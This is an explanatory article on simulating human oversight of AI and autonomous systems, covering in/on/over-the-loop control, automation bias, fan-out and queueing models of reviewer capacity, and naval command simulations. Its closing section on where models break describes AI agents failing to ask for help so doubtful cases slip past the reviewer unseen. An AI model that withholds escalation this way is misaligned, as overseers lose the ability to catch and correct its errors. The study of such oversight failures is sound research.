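# Simulation Methods for Evaluating Human-AI Oversight Structures

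## Oversight arrangements and how a simulation compares them

An oversight arrangement is the set of rules that fixes who decides, who checks, who can stop an action, and how much time and staff they have. Simulations compare different ways of dividing a decision between people and AI systems by running an artificial version of the task under each arrangement. A bank, an air traffic authority or an army could test several arrangements in real operations, but that is slow and expensive, and with weapons or aircraft a bad arrangement can kill people. Most of the work is military, and the simulations range from computer programs with no human participants to exercises that put officers around a map or a live operator in front of a screen.

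### One decision under three arrangements

The US counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system (C-RAM) defends air bases against mortar fire. Radars detect an incoming round, a computer calculates its path, and a rapid-firing gun has a short time to destroy it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the role of C-RAM's operators.

With a person in the loop, the computer tracks the round, but the gun fires only after an operator checks that the object is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button. C-RAM works like this. At least 30 countries have similar defensive weapons with a mode that puts the person on the loop, where the gun fires by itself while the operator watches and can halt it. With a person over the loop, nobody watches the individual shots. A commander would decide beforehand what the gun may shoot at,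 which parts of the sky are off limits and when the system must hand a case back to a person, and would review the log afterwards.

These arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026) base their definitions on much the same point in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. With a person in the loop, the process produces no decision without that person's contribution. With a person on the loop, the process runs to its end by default, but the person can prevent, change or override the result. One widely used scale of automation levels places "acts if the human approves" just one level below "acts unless the human vetoes in time". Baum and Laux regard that step as a change in kind, because the person's silence blocks the action at the first level and allows it at the second.

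"Over the loop" is the least settled of the terms. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use it for a person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Baum and Laux treat limits set in advance as a variety of on-the-loop control, which they call anticipatory. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply this idea to AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out many steps on their own. In their example, an agent handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. Approving every item herself would make the agent pointless, so she writes down rules, values and conditions for escalation, lets the agent work, inspects the record and revises the rules. She still has a good deal of control, whereas Scharre reserves "out of the loop" for a machine that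 nobody can supervise and stop in time.

Real systems mix these arrangements. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver may be able to adjust the brake's sensitivity beforehand. "In the loop" therefore describes a person's role in one decision, and the same person can have different roles in different decisions made by the same machine.

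The two arrangements differ mainly in when the operator can intervene. Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do between the moment it starts to fail and the moment a person corrects it. Suppose a fault makes the gun engage a wrong target every four seconds, and the operator needs twenty seconds to notice and shut it down. With the operator on the loop, the gun makes five wrong engagements. An attentive operator in the loop can refuse the first one. But if checking a target takes six seconds and a real mortar round lands in five, the gun with an operator in the loop cannot fire in time to defend the base.

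### Command, control, oversight and delegation

Armed forces treat these questions as part of command and control (C2), which is the exercise of authority over assigned forces or resources, together with the procedures and systems that support it. Command is the authority to decide what to do, and control is keeping actions in line with that decision. Delegation gives a person or machine authority to decide or act within stated limits.

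*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines oversight broadly as supervision of an AI system by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides it into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. For example, a radiologist spots a false negative in an AI tool's output, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it, and changes the report. Any of these steps can fail while the others go well, and each takes time.

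Baum and Laux argue that a person in the right position also needs the capacity, information and authority to make that position effective. Someone who signs everything is still a gate in the causal sense, but provides no useful check.

Delegating a task changes how a supervisor controls it but does not remove the need for control. Baum and colleagues use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of what a supervisor of automation does: plan the task, teach it to the machine, monitor, intervene, and learn from the result. The more a machine does by itself, the less monitoring can achieve, so the supervisor puts more effort into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. Management theory describes delegation to people in similar terms. One large difference is that human subordinates learn the purpose of an order through training and conversation, and their manager can ask whether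 they understood it. Baum and colleagues argue that somebody has to write the purpose out for an AI agent.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

All of this assumes that the person supervises the machine. Military writers disagree about whether that will remain the normal case, and their disagreement has produced two images that recur in the simulation literature.

A centaur is a team in which a human directs machines. Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, took the name from chess, where for some years after Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue, players competed in partnership with chess programs. He argues that machines are fast and precise but fail, often badly, outside the conditions their designers planned for. People are slower but adapt better. In his 2016 study, Scharre separates three jobs a human does in an attack. As essential operator, the person makes the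 weapon work; as moral agent, the person judges whether the attack is justified; and as fail-safe, the person stops it when something goes wrong. He illustrates all three with an American crew over Serbia in 1999 who were steering a missile toward a suspected radar, saw what looked like a church steeple seconds before impact, and ditched the weapon in a field. Machines can increasingly take over the operator's job. The other two are much harder to automate, so Scharre would keep a person for them wherever there is time.

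Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, call a team of humans under the control, supervision or command of an AI a minotaur, after the creature with a bull's head and a human body. They expect such teams mainly because AI is already better at the thinking parts of war than robots are at the physical parts, which makes it easier to replace the officer who picks targets than the soldier who hauls ammunition through mud. Civilian work has already moved this way in Amazon's warehouses, where algorithms decide what to fetch and from where, and people fetch it. Speed also favors minotaurs, because an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that does not. There is also a moral case for them if AI direction prevents friendly fire and keeps soldiers alive.

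Sparrow and Henschke take seriously the objection that a machine that sends people to their deaths treats them as mere means, and the related objection that its power over them is arbitrary because it cannot take part in giving reasons. They concede that much the same objections apply to human generals. They also admit that the contrast between minotaurs and centaurs is overdrawn, because a squad that takes orders from an AI is a minotaur, but if a human officer commands the AI, the company as a whole may be a centaur.

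Scharre and Sparrow narrowed their disagreement somewhat in a podcast debate, the U.S. Army War College's *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* (2023). Scharre granted that chess no longer supports his centaur image, since programs are now so strong that a human partner only gets in the way. But he replied that there may be tasks only humans should do, even when machines can do them better, and that societies have some choice in how they adopt a technology.

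The disagreement is sharpest over C-RAM. Scharre considers it the model centaur because a person authorises every engagement, so a fault cannot carry over from one shot to the next. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that it is really a minotaur, because an operator who almost never contradicts the computer is carrying out its decisions. Both accounts describe the same formal arrangement, so an experimenter could settle the matter by measuring how often the operator refuses when the computer is wrong.

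### Two ways a human check fails

Sparrow and Henschke base their suspicion on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there is evidence against it. They expect soldiers to treat that advice as orders, particularly when the machine draws on more sensors than the soldier can see. Barry and Wilcox, writing for the Modern War Institute, call the result "minotaur drift": a headquarters sets up a human-led team, but under the pressure of combat the staff stop exercising the judgement the design relied on. Darapaneni and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to remain aware of automation bias.

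Loss of situation awareness is different from automation bias, in which an operator has the evidence on the screen but defers to the system anyway. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) traces its loss to three sources: problems of monitoring, vigilance and trust; poor feedback from opaque systems; and the lower engagement of people who have little to do. An operator who has lost situation awareness must regain it before doing anything useful.

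A modeller would represent automation bias as the probability of accepting a wrong recommendation, and lost awareness as a delay before a competent response or as no response. Keeping either value fixed across arrangements would leave out what the National Academies report calls the "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable the automation is, the less ready its overseers are to take over when it fails.

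### The five parts of a comparison

Darapaneni and colleagues offer an easier case to analyze. An AI agent at a lender reads repayment histories and proposes what to do about each account: restructure the loan, send it to collection, or freeze it. It makes about three hundred proposals a day for human review. Like any simulated comparison of oversight arrangements, one for this agent has five parts.

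- The arrangement being varied, for instance a reviewer who must approve each proposal against one who can veto it within an hour.
- The actors: the reviewers, the agent, the borrowers, perhaps a manager who handles appeals.
- The task environment, which here means how many proposals arrive, how fast, how many are wrong and how hard the errors are to see.
- The resources: staff, time, communications and computing.
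- The outcome measure, such as wrongful freezes, bad debts missed, or hours of delay.

Types of simulation differ in which of these are real, and the US military classifies its simulations in the same way. *Integrating Human-AI Teaming into Modeling and Simulation* (Holland, Whitaker and colleagues, 2025) describes the three categories. "Live" simulations use real people and real equipment, "virtual" simulations use real people and simulated equipment (such as a pilot in a flight simulator), and "constructive" simulations simulate both. The paper adds AI as a separate kind of actor and argues that it should always be the real software, since running the program is more practical than imitating it. Abstract models often represent the AI only as an error rate instead.

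| Type | People | AI system | Task environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete-event simulation | Simulated, often as working times and error rates | Usually simulated in the same way | Simulated as a stream of events |
| Agent-based simulation | Simulated, each following individual rules | Simulated by rules, or real software | Simulated |
| Wargame | Usually real players | Real, simulated, or played by a person | Simulated conflict or crisis |
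| Live-player trial | Real | Real, or scripted by the experimenter | Simulated task |

A discrete-event simulation jumps from one event to the next. If proposals arrive at minutes 0, 1 and 2, and each review takes two minutes, a single reviewer finishes at minutes 2, 4 and 6, so the second proposal waits one minute and the third waits two. With a second reviewer, no proposal waits. The method suits questions about queues and delay.

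In an agent-based simulation, the modeller writes rules for many actors and observes how they behave together. The rules might have each reviewer trust the AI agent a little more after every correct proposal and copy colleagues' habits. The modeller could then see whether a whole office gradually starts approving everything.

A wargame is a simulated conflict or crisis whose course depends on the players' decisions, with an umpire or a computer working out the consequences. Language models now sometimes take the players' seats, and such a player counts as a simulated person. A live-player trial also uses real people, but as an experiment: many participants do the same simulated task under conditions that the experimenter controls. (Simulation engineers call this "human-in-the-loop" simulation, even when the arrangement on trial puts the person on the loop or over it.)

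### Holding resources equal

Suppose the lender simulates two designs. In one, three reviewers must approve every proposal. In the other, a single reviewer is on the loop and looks only at the 60 proposals that an alarm flags. If the approval design catches more errors, that may only be because it has more reviewers, so the result doesn't show that approval itself is safer. Over an eight-hour day, three reviewers have 4 minutes 48 seconds for each of 300 proposals, while one reviewer with the same duty would have 96 seconds.

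The remedy is to run both arrangements at both staffing levels. The figures below are invented, and show errors caught out of 20.

| | One reviewer | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop, all 300 proposals | 8 | 16 |
| On the loop, 60 flagged proposals | 11 | 14 |

The lender's original comparison, 16 against 11, could not have shown that the better arrangement depends on the number of reviewers. With equal staff, a lone reviewer does better with the alarm, because 96 seconds is too short to find much. Three reviewers do better when they must approve everything, because they have time to find errors that the alarm misses.

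Equal staffing is not always the right rule, though. If the purpose of putting people on the loop is to save staff, it makes more sense to fix the acceptable number of missed errors and compare how many people each arrangement needs to meet it. Equal headcount also need not mean equal attention per decision, because a supervisor's attention is limited. The experimenter should choose what to equalise and report the choice.

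Communications need the same care, because approval from a distance requires a working link and an enemy will try to jam it. Scharre distinguishes three rules for an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact: it may attack only targets that people have already authorised, it may also use limited force to defend itself, or it may go on to attack new targets that nobody has approved. If the simulated link never drops, these rules all produce the same behaviour, and remote approval looks more dependable than it would be under jamming. A comparison can also mislead if the AI in one arrangement runs on a stronger model or has longer to work on each case, because that arrangement's advantage may have nothing to do with the human's role.

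## How many AI agents can one person supervise

Queueing models estimate how many machines one person can supervise. They treat the supervisor as a server, like a cashier. Machines request help, the requests wait in line, and the supervisor handles them one at a time. Robotics researchers published the basic formula in the early 2000s, and military researchers then extended it to people supervising several uncrewed aircraft. Most of the measurements below come from that work, because figures for AI agents are scarce.

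### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines or AI agents one person can supervise effectively. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) derives it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably after the person stops attending to it. The paper's simplest example is a robot that drives in one compass direction until it meets a rock or a tree, then stops and waits. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get the robot going again, including the time to work out what is wrong.

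One full cycle of a robot therefore lasts neglect time (NT) plus interaction time (IT), and the person is busy for only the second part. The robot takes up a share of the person's attention equal to IT / (NT + IT). Dividing the whole of that attention by one robot's share gives the number of robots:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose an AI agent works for 28 minutes, then needs two minutes of a reviewer's time. It takes up one-fifteenth of the reviewer's time, so the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is 15. Nehme and Cummings (2007) picture this as a timeline in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*. The reviewer starts the first agent, spends the next 28 minutes on 14 others, and returns just as the first one needs help again.

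Making a robot more independent doesn't always raise fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can work alone for a long time after receiving instructions in formal logic, but the instructions take so long to write that the user gains nothing. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it usually gets less done. A user who distrusts a robot will step in early, so neglect time measured in actual use depends partly on the user.

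Interaction time is hard to measure directly because users spend most of it thinking. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measure fan-out and the time a robot stays active, then calculate interaction effort from the equation. To measure fan-out, an experimenter can either add robots until performance stops improving, which takes many trials, or give the user more robots than anyone could handle and count how many are working acceptably at a typical moment. Both methods can underestimate fan-out for reasons unrelated to the user, such as when a search area contains only two targets and a third robot has nothing to do.

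### Waiting in line

As Nehme and Cummings point out, the formula assumes that requests never overlap, and that the supervisor never sits idle while a machine needs help and always turns to the right machine. In practice, requests overlap and form a queue.

Take twelve agents that each send two requests an hour to a reviewer who needs two minutes on average. That makes 24 requests and 48 minutes of work an hour, so the reviewer's utilization, the share of working time that the work takes up, is 80%. The simplest queueing model, known as M/M/1, has one server, random arrivals and random service times. In that model the average time from sending a request to getting an answer is

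time = 1 / (requests the reviewer can handle per hour − requests that arrive per hour)

Here that is 1 / (30 − 24) of an hour, or 10 minutes. The request spends eight minutes waiting and two minutes in review.

| Agents | Utilization | Average time per request | Requests open at a typical moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 6 minutes | 2 |
| 12 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 13 | 87% | 15 minutes | 6.5 |
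| 14 | 93% | 30 minutes | 14 |
| 15 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

With 15 agents, requests arrive on average exactly as fast as the reviewer can answer them. The reviewer has no spare capacity to make up for time lost during lulls, so the backlog tends to keep growing. Yet the fan-out formula gives 15 as the number of agents the reviewer can supervise.

Adding a second reviewer to the same queue of twelve agents cuts the average time from 10 minutes to about 2.4, although the work per person only halves. If the two reviewers instead take six agents each in separate queues, the average is 3.3 minutes, because one reviewer is sometimes idle while agents wait for the other.

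These figures depend on what an agent does while it waits. The M/M/1 model assumes that agents keep sending requests at the same rate even when earlier ones are unanswered, but many agents would stop and wait. If all 15 agents do so, and work for an average of 28 minutes between getting an answer and sending the next request, the queue no longer grows without limit. Each request is answered in about seven minutes, and the 15 agents do about as much work as 13 would with no queue. A modeller who ignores what agents do while waiting could make the same arrangement look either unworkable or easily manageable.

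### Problems the operator hasn't noticed

A queue contains only the problems that the supervisor knows about. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a second source of delay, which is the time a vehicle spends in trouble before the operator realises it. With WT as the total of both delays, their version of the formula is

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

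For the agent that works 28 minutes and needs two minutes of help, adding an average wait of two minutes cuts fan-out from 15 to 8. This reduction is probably too large, because a waiting machine doesn't take up the supervisor's attention the way interacting with it does. The wait also depends on the number of machines, so a value measured with one team size may be wrong for another. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a more conservative upper limit, not as an exact prediction.

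To measure the waits, they had twelve people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against enemy air defenses. Nine of the twelve were reserve officer trainees or active-duty officers. Each participant played two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for a change of plan and one with thirteen. Three people used each of four versions of the software:

- a text table of the schedule;
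- a graphical timeline;
- a timeline with warnings of busy periods and advice on how to avoid them;
- a timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto.

Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in the queue. Including all the delays lowered Cummings and Mitchell's capacity estimates for the busier session by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The smallest drop, 36%, was for the version with the veto, which put the operator on the loop and should have removed most of the queueing.

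The version that gave advice did surprisingly badly. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, lost track of the aircraft, and then faced several difficult changes of plan at once. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the four is tentative. The measure of awareness is also indirect, because the experimenters counted operators as unaware whenever an aircraft needed help and they did nothing, even if they had seen the problem and were thinking about it. Even so, unnoticed problems caused so much more delay than waiting in the queue that a model of the queue alone would have left out the main cause.

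### Discrete-event models of an operator

A discrete-event simulation can model a whole mission, with several types of vehicle and an operator who must choose among them, while a formula gives only one average. Nehme (2009) built such a simulation in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* and checked it against the results of 74 people who played the same task online for ten minutes.

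Each player supervised five vehicles that travelled to search areas. When a vehicle arrived, the player panned and zoomed its camera to find an object. Players could also redirect vehicles to closer areas, assign idle ones, and steer them around threats. One group had five identical medium-altitude drones. Another had three of these drones and two slower underwater vehicles. The third had two of each, plus a high-altitude drone that scouted for new targets and needed only a click.

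The model represented the player as a single server. Its inputs were how often each kind of event occurred, how long players took to deal with it, and which event they chose when several were waiting. Nehme ran it 5,000 times. For all three teams, its average score, waiting time and utilization fell within the 95% confidence intervals around the players' results.

That was a fairly easy test, since the inputs came from the same players whose results the model then reproduced. In a harder test, Nehme used data from the team with two vehicle types to predict results for the other two teams. The prediction for the five identical drones was good. For the team with three vehicle types, the model underestimated utilization and overestimated the score. These players had less to do, with a utilization of 53.7% against 63.9% in the team that supplied the data, and they took longer over each search,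 27.6 seconds instead of 24.4. Perhaps they searched more slowly because they felt they had time to spare, although Nehme notes that the experiment couldn't establish the cause.

The model predicted that team's waiting time accurately, but only because two errors cancelled out. It made searches too short, which should have reduced the waits. It also had simulated players redirect vehicles before attending to waiting searches, while many real players did the searches first, and this lengthened the waits. Anyone who checked only the waiting times would have concluded that the model represented this team well.

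In both errors, people changed how they worked when the workload changed. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, modeled one such change. In an experiment with 74 participants, high utilization went together with longer waits from inattention. They added this relation to their simulation, so that a busier simulated operator took longer to notice the next problem. The revised model reproduced the data more accurately and made better predictions for other teams.

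Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which performance dropped markedly when utilization exceeded 70%. For the reviewer with two-minute requests, a 70% ceiling means 21 requests an hour, or ten agents instead of 15. This threshold is a rule of thumb. Boredom can also make people lose track, so the lowest utilization isn't necessarily the safest. Researchers also measure busy time differently. Nehme excluded time players spent only watching the screen, so a player at 54% utilization may have had little spare time.

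Nehme also used the model to find changes that could cut the vehicles' average waiting time by 30%. Nehme implemented some of these changes, and a new round of experiments with live players confirmed their predicted benefit. This is better evidence for the method than the replication, because the model correctly predicted the effect of changes that no one had tried yet.

### What carries over to AI agents

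A camera search in the vehicle studies takes about 25 seconds and has a right answer, but a request from a software agent might be for permission to open a file or for a check of a thousand lines of code. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the management term "span of control", which means the number of subordinates one manager can handle. They write that it is crucial to establish how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with few enough errors. They give no number, and expect it to vary with the task and with how serious a mistake would be.

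Other work from 2026 describes the same bottleneck, also without measuring it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, by Foster (2026), treats a supervisor's attention as scarce because one person might supervise a single agent in detail but cannot do the same for hundreds. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents already act too fast and too often for the person who is legally responsible for them to keep up with them. It cites research that finds the strain is greatest when a task is easy to perform but hard to verify. In the formula, such a task has a long interaction time even if the agent does its part quickly.

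*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, identifies four forms of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it live, and reviewing the result. A queue of approval requests covers at most part of this work. If a developer spends a quarter of each hour writing instructions and reading finished work, only 45 minutes remain for requests, which is too little for the twelve agents' 48 minutes of requests.

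The developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found repeated permission requests tiresome, and time pressure reduced their attention further. One said that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Donmez and colleagues found something similar with vehicle operators, but interviews can't provide the curve a simulation needs. For now, anyone simulating the supervision of AI agents has to measure neglect and interaction times for the particular task rather than borrow the vehicle figures.

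### How much work to delegate

The queue models take the stream of requests as given. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) instead optimizes how much of each type of task to give an AI agent when people must review its output. It minimizes the oversight burden needed to meet a quality target, rather than dividing up a fixed number of review hours, and separately checks whether review capacity is sufficient to achieve that target.

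For each type of task, σ is the share of outputs the agent gets right before anyone corrects them, and α, between 0 and 1, is how much of that work goes to the agent under supervision. Leaving out the paper's integrals over time and task space, the problem is to choose the values of α that

minimize the sum of α² / √(σ(1 − σ)), while the average of α × σ stays at or above the target

Because of the square, each addition of work to one type of task adds a larger penalty than the last. The divisor comes from a statistical measure called Fisher information, and it raises the penalty where the agent is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In the solution, α is proportional to σ√(σ(1 − σ)), up to a ceiling for each task type. Azevedo calls this a "water-filling" rule, after a method in communications engineering for dividing power among channels.

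The allocation peaks for task types where the agent is right 75% of the time. Task types at 95% get about 64% of the peak amount, and those at 30% get about 42%. It seems odd to delegate less of the work that the agent does best. Azevedo explains that review rarely finds errors there, but that is a reason to review less rather than to delegate less. The symbol α stands for delegated work in the definition and for review effort in the argument for the squared cost, so the rule is hard to use as staffing advice. If the agent is equally good at everything, the rule treats all tasks alike.

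The capacity check is more directly useful. If a reviewer catches a share c of the errors in whatever he or she reviews, the share of outputs that needs review is

(target − σ) / ((1 − σ) × c)

Suppose an agent is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of its errors, and the target is 80% accuracy. The reviewer must then check at least 85% of outputs, so someone who can check 30 an hour could support an agent that produces about 35 an hour. Checking every output would raise accuracy only to about 84%, so this agent and reviewer could not reach a target of 90%.

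Azevedo tested the theory in simulations with 80 to 144 task cells and 20 to 30 random seeds. Sending work to the right reviewer and prioritizing uncertain items raised quality from 0.545 to 0.579. Losing review capacity lowered quality by 0.106, about three times as much as the next-worst fault. The simulations also showed what the paper calls masking. If an agent is right 67% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, the finished work is 90% correct, and a manager who sees only that work may decide that the agent no longer needs a reviewer. In the simulations, a policy that relied on corrected results gave the agent 36% too much authority.

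The simulator and the theory share the same assumptions, so their close agreement mostly confirms that the algebra is right. Azevedo acknowledges this and the lack of any comparison with strong alternatives such as queue-aware scheduling. The assumption that conflicts most with the vehicle experiments is that the reviewer's catch rate stays fixed regardless of workload.

### A minimum time between orders

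Wargame programs also need some limit on command, since a computer player could otherwise give orders to every unit at once. In Ground War, the simple combat simulation that Goodman and Lucas (2020) use in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, two sides move forces along the lines of a network map, and each order sends some number of troops from one point to the next. A command-and-control parameter sets the minimum number of ticks, the game's units of time, between orders. It represents both a human commander's limited mental capacity and the time orders take to reach the troops.

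If the parameter is 20, a commander can start an order at most once every 20 ticks, however many forces are on the map. If two forces come under threat at once, the commander can move one immediately but must wait 20 ticks to order the other to move. An experimenter could compare a human headquarters with an automated one by giving each a different value for this parameter.

Using one number for both communication delay and decision time is a drawback in such a comparison. A commander who is slow to decide holds up the next order, but a slow radio only delays an order's arrival, and the commander can issue another one meanwhile. The single parameter treats both delays as holding up the next order, so it would exaggerate the harm from slow communications. The interval is also the same for every order, however hard the decision. Goodman and Lucas tested how well computer players predict their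 opponents, so their experiments offer no evidence on how the interval affects who wins.

### Where these models break

The assumption that requests arrive at random is convenient but often wrong. For example, twelve agents that use the same database will all ask for help when it goes down. Suppose the twelve agents make 24 requests an hour and each takes the reviewer exactly two minutes. If the requests arrive at even intervals, none of them waits, and each is finished in two minutes. If all twelve agents ask at the same moment every half hour, the average is 13 minutes and the last agent gets its answer after 24. The reviewer's utilization is 80% in both cases, and also in the random case, where the average is 10 minutes. Utilization alone is therefore a poor guide to delay unless the modeller also knows how requests cluster.

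Hurried reviewing is a worse problem because it makes the results look better. If the reviewer of twelve agents spends one minute on each request instead of two, the average delay drops from 10 minutes to 1 minute 40 seconds. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it, whether from fatigue or automation bias, would shorten the delay further, and a simulation that measures only delay would rank that arrangement first. To avoid this, the modeller has to make the chance of catching an error depend on the time spent and how busy the reviewer is, and count the errors that get through. Estimating those relationships requires experiments with real reviewers and planted errors.

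The last failure, agents not asking for help when they should, is hard to see even in a good log because it also shortens the queue. If the twelve agents send only half the requests they should, the average time falls to 3.3 minutes, and the reviewer looks less busy and more responsive while half of the doubtful cases go through unchecked. Foster notes that an agent may have to judge when to ask for help, so the supervisor's workload depends partly on the agent's judgement. Olsen and Goodrich's definition of neglect time can help catch this failure, because neglect time ends when performance drops below an acceptable level, whether or not the machine has asked for anything. An experimenter who times only the gaps between requests would calculate an unlimited fan-out for an agent that never asks. Measuring neglect time properly requires checking a sample of the work that the agent never flagged.

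## Simulating organizations that delegate work to machines

A model of one supervisor working through a queue leaves out most of what happens in an organization, where the supervisor has a boss, tasks depend on each other, and a mistake in one office makes work for the next. Organization simulators try to include all of this. *Computational Experimentation to Understand C2 for Teams of Autonomous Systems and People* (Nissen and Place, 2014), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, uses a simulator called POWer to study a naval force whose aircraft become increasingly independent.

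The researchers start by asking when people should command autonomous systems and when people should work under them, a question they thought hardly anyone was asking. They cite a *Scientific American* article, "My Boss the Robot", as evidence that machines in charge of people sometimes get better results. Their experiment tests how well the Navy's existing chain of command copes with different aircraft. Every model in it keeps that chain of command, with people at the top, so the experiment can't answer their question.

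### How POWer simulates work

POWer adapts an older simulator of project organizations, the Virtual Design Team, to military use. It combines agent-based and discrete-event simulation. Each actor represents a person or a group and has an in-tray of assigned work, messages and meetings. How fast an actor finishes an item depends on the actor's skill at that kind of task, its backlog, the item's priority and the number of interruptions.

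Some tasks produce an exception, which means the actor needs information, needs a decision from above, or has found an error. The actor takes the exception to its supervisor, who also has a full in-tray, so the actor may have to wait.

POWer counts three kinds of indirect work besides the tasks themselves. Rework is the effort of correcting mistakes. Coordination covers meetings, messages and radio calls. Waiting is paid time in which people can't work because information or a decision hasn't arrived.

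In Nissen and Place's model, a rework link with a strength of 0.10 connects a drone crew's search to the navigation task before it. Navigation takes about three hours, so if the crew reaches its search area and finds nothing useful, the failed search adds roughly 18 minutes of flying. If the crew needs a decision before it can move, it also waits for the ship's command staff to reach its request, and the staff may have to ask the level above.

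POWer has two risk measures, both based on mistakes that nobody corrects. Functional risk is the effort needed to fix the leftover mistakes within units, as a percentage of the total cost of the work. Mission risk is the same percentage for mistakes that cross from one unit to another, so a mission risk of 70% describes the effort needed for fixes, not the chance that a mission fails.

### Degrees of autonomy and levels of interdependence

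The simulated mission sends two aircraft to find and follow ships at sea for a nominal 24 hours. It involves four levels of command: the task force, the task group, the ship or carrier air wing, and the aircrews. Nissen and Place adapted their autonomy scale from one for self-driving cars and added the highest degree.

| Degree | How the aircraft works | Aircraft in the model | Aviation skill setting |
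|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | People on board fly it and operate its sensors | F/A-18 jet, MH-60 helicopter | Medium |
| D1 | People do both by remote control | ScanEagle | Low |
| D2 | It flies a programmed route, and people operate the sensors remotely | FireScout | Low |
| D3 | Flight and sensors both follow a program | Triton | Low |
| D4 | It chooses its own route and targets | Future aircraft | Medium |
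| D5 | It does the same at least as well as a crewed aircraft | Future aircraft | High |

The other dimension is how much the two aircraft depend on each other. Nissen and Place took three levels from the organization theorist James Thompson and added a fourth.

- Pooled: the aircraft search separate areas and have no direct contact.
- Sequential: what one aircraft finds tells the next one where to look.
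- Reciprocal: the aircraft share the same airspace and keep adjusting to each other.
- Integrated: a crewed and an uncrewed aircraft do this together.

Six degrees and four levels make 24 combinations. Nissen and Place built more than 36 models to cover them, because several types of aircraft and ship fit some combinations. They ran each model 50 times. They don't report separate results for sequential missions, which hardly differed from pooled ones in this setting. They also ran pairs of identical aircraft under the integrated settings, although by their own definition such a pair can't be integrated. Those extra runs are very useful for interpreting the results.

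### Results, and the settings behind them

In the table, groups of three figures are for the pooled, reciprocal and integrated settings. Cost and functional risk are for pooled missions.

| Pair of aircraft | Duration (hours) | Work cost | Functional risk | Mission risk (%) | Largest backlog (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F/A-18 (D0) | 30.2 / 33.3 / 45.6 | $59,100 | 40% | 37 / 38 / 74 | 1.8 / 1.7 / 18.1 |
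| ScanEagle (D1) | 34.2 / 44.6 / 62.4 | $4,200 | 52% | 27 / 27 / 53 | 2.0 / 6.4 / 13.8 |
| FireScout (D2) | 34.2 / 44.7 / 62.0 | $25,300 | 73% | 37 / 36 / 74 | 2.1 / 6.4 / 13.6 |
| Triton (D3) | 34.1 / 44.6 / 62.2 | $12,700 | 62% | 32 / 32 / 60 | 2.0 / 6.4 / 13.8 |
| Future aircraft (D4) | 30.3 / 33.3 / 46.0 | $3,000 | 40% | 26 / 27 / 54 | 1.0 / 1.7 / 6.8 |
| Future aircraft (D5) | 30.1 / 30.0 / 32.9 | $2,000 | 36% | 28 / 26 / 54 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 3.9 |

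A mixed pair, an MH-60 helicopter with a ScanEagle drone, did worst on time. It needed about 70 hours for the 24-hour mission, and at one point one actor had 27 hours of work waiting.

Nissen and Place conclude that the drones of 2014 take longer and leave more mistakes than crewed aircraft, so they need more or better command staff. They also conclude that flying together makes everything harder, that mixing crewed and uncrewed aircraft is hardest, and that the Navy's tall hierarchy will need redesigning. They print nearly all their settings, so readers can check where each result comes from.

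The differences between degrees of autonomy come mostly from the skill settings. An F/A-18 crew and a D4 aircraft have the same skill and experience in the model, and their missions last 30.2 and 30.3 hours. D4 and D5 differ only in skill, so D5's whole advantage comes from raising that setting from medium to high. (D4 is defined as falling short of crewed aircraft, but its skill setting makes it their equal.) The three existing drones have the same low skill and finish within six minutes of each other on pooled missions, even though a person steers one by hand and another flies itself. The model represents autonomy almost entirely through skill, experience, cost and the number of people.

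Nissen and Place chose the low setting because drone crews had trained for fewer hours and the Navy had decades of experience with crewed flight. That was reasonable in 2014, but it makes the slower missions more an assumption than a finding. The costs are also inputs, which they call very rough. They gave both future aircraft the same price per flight hour as the small ScanEagle.

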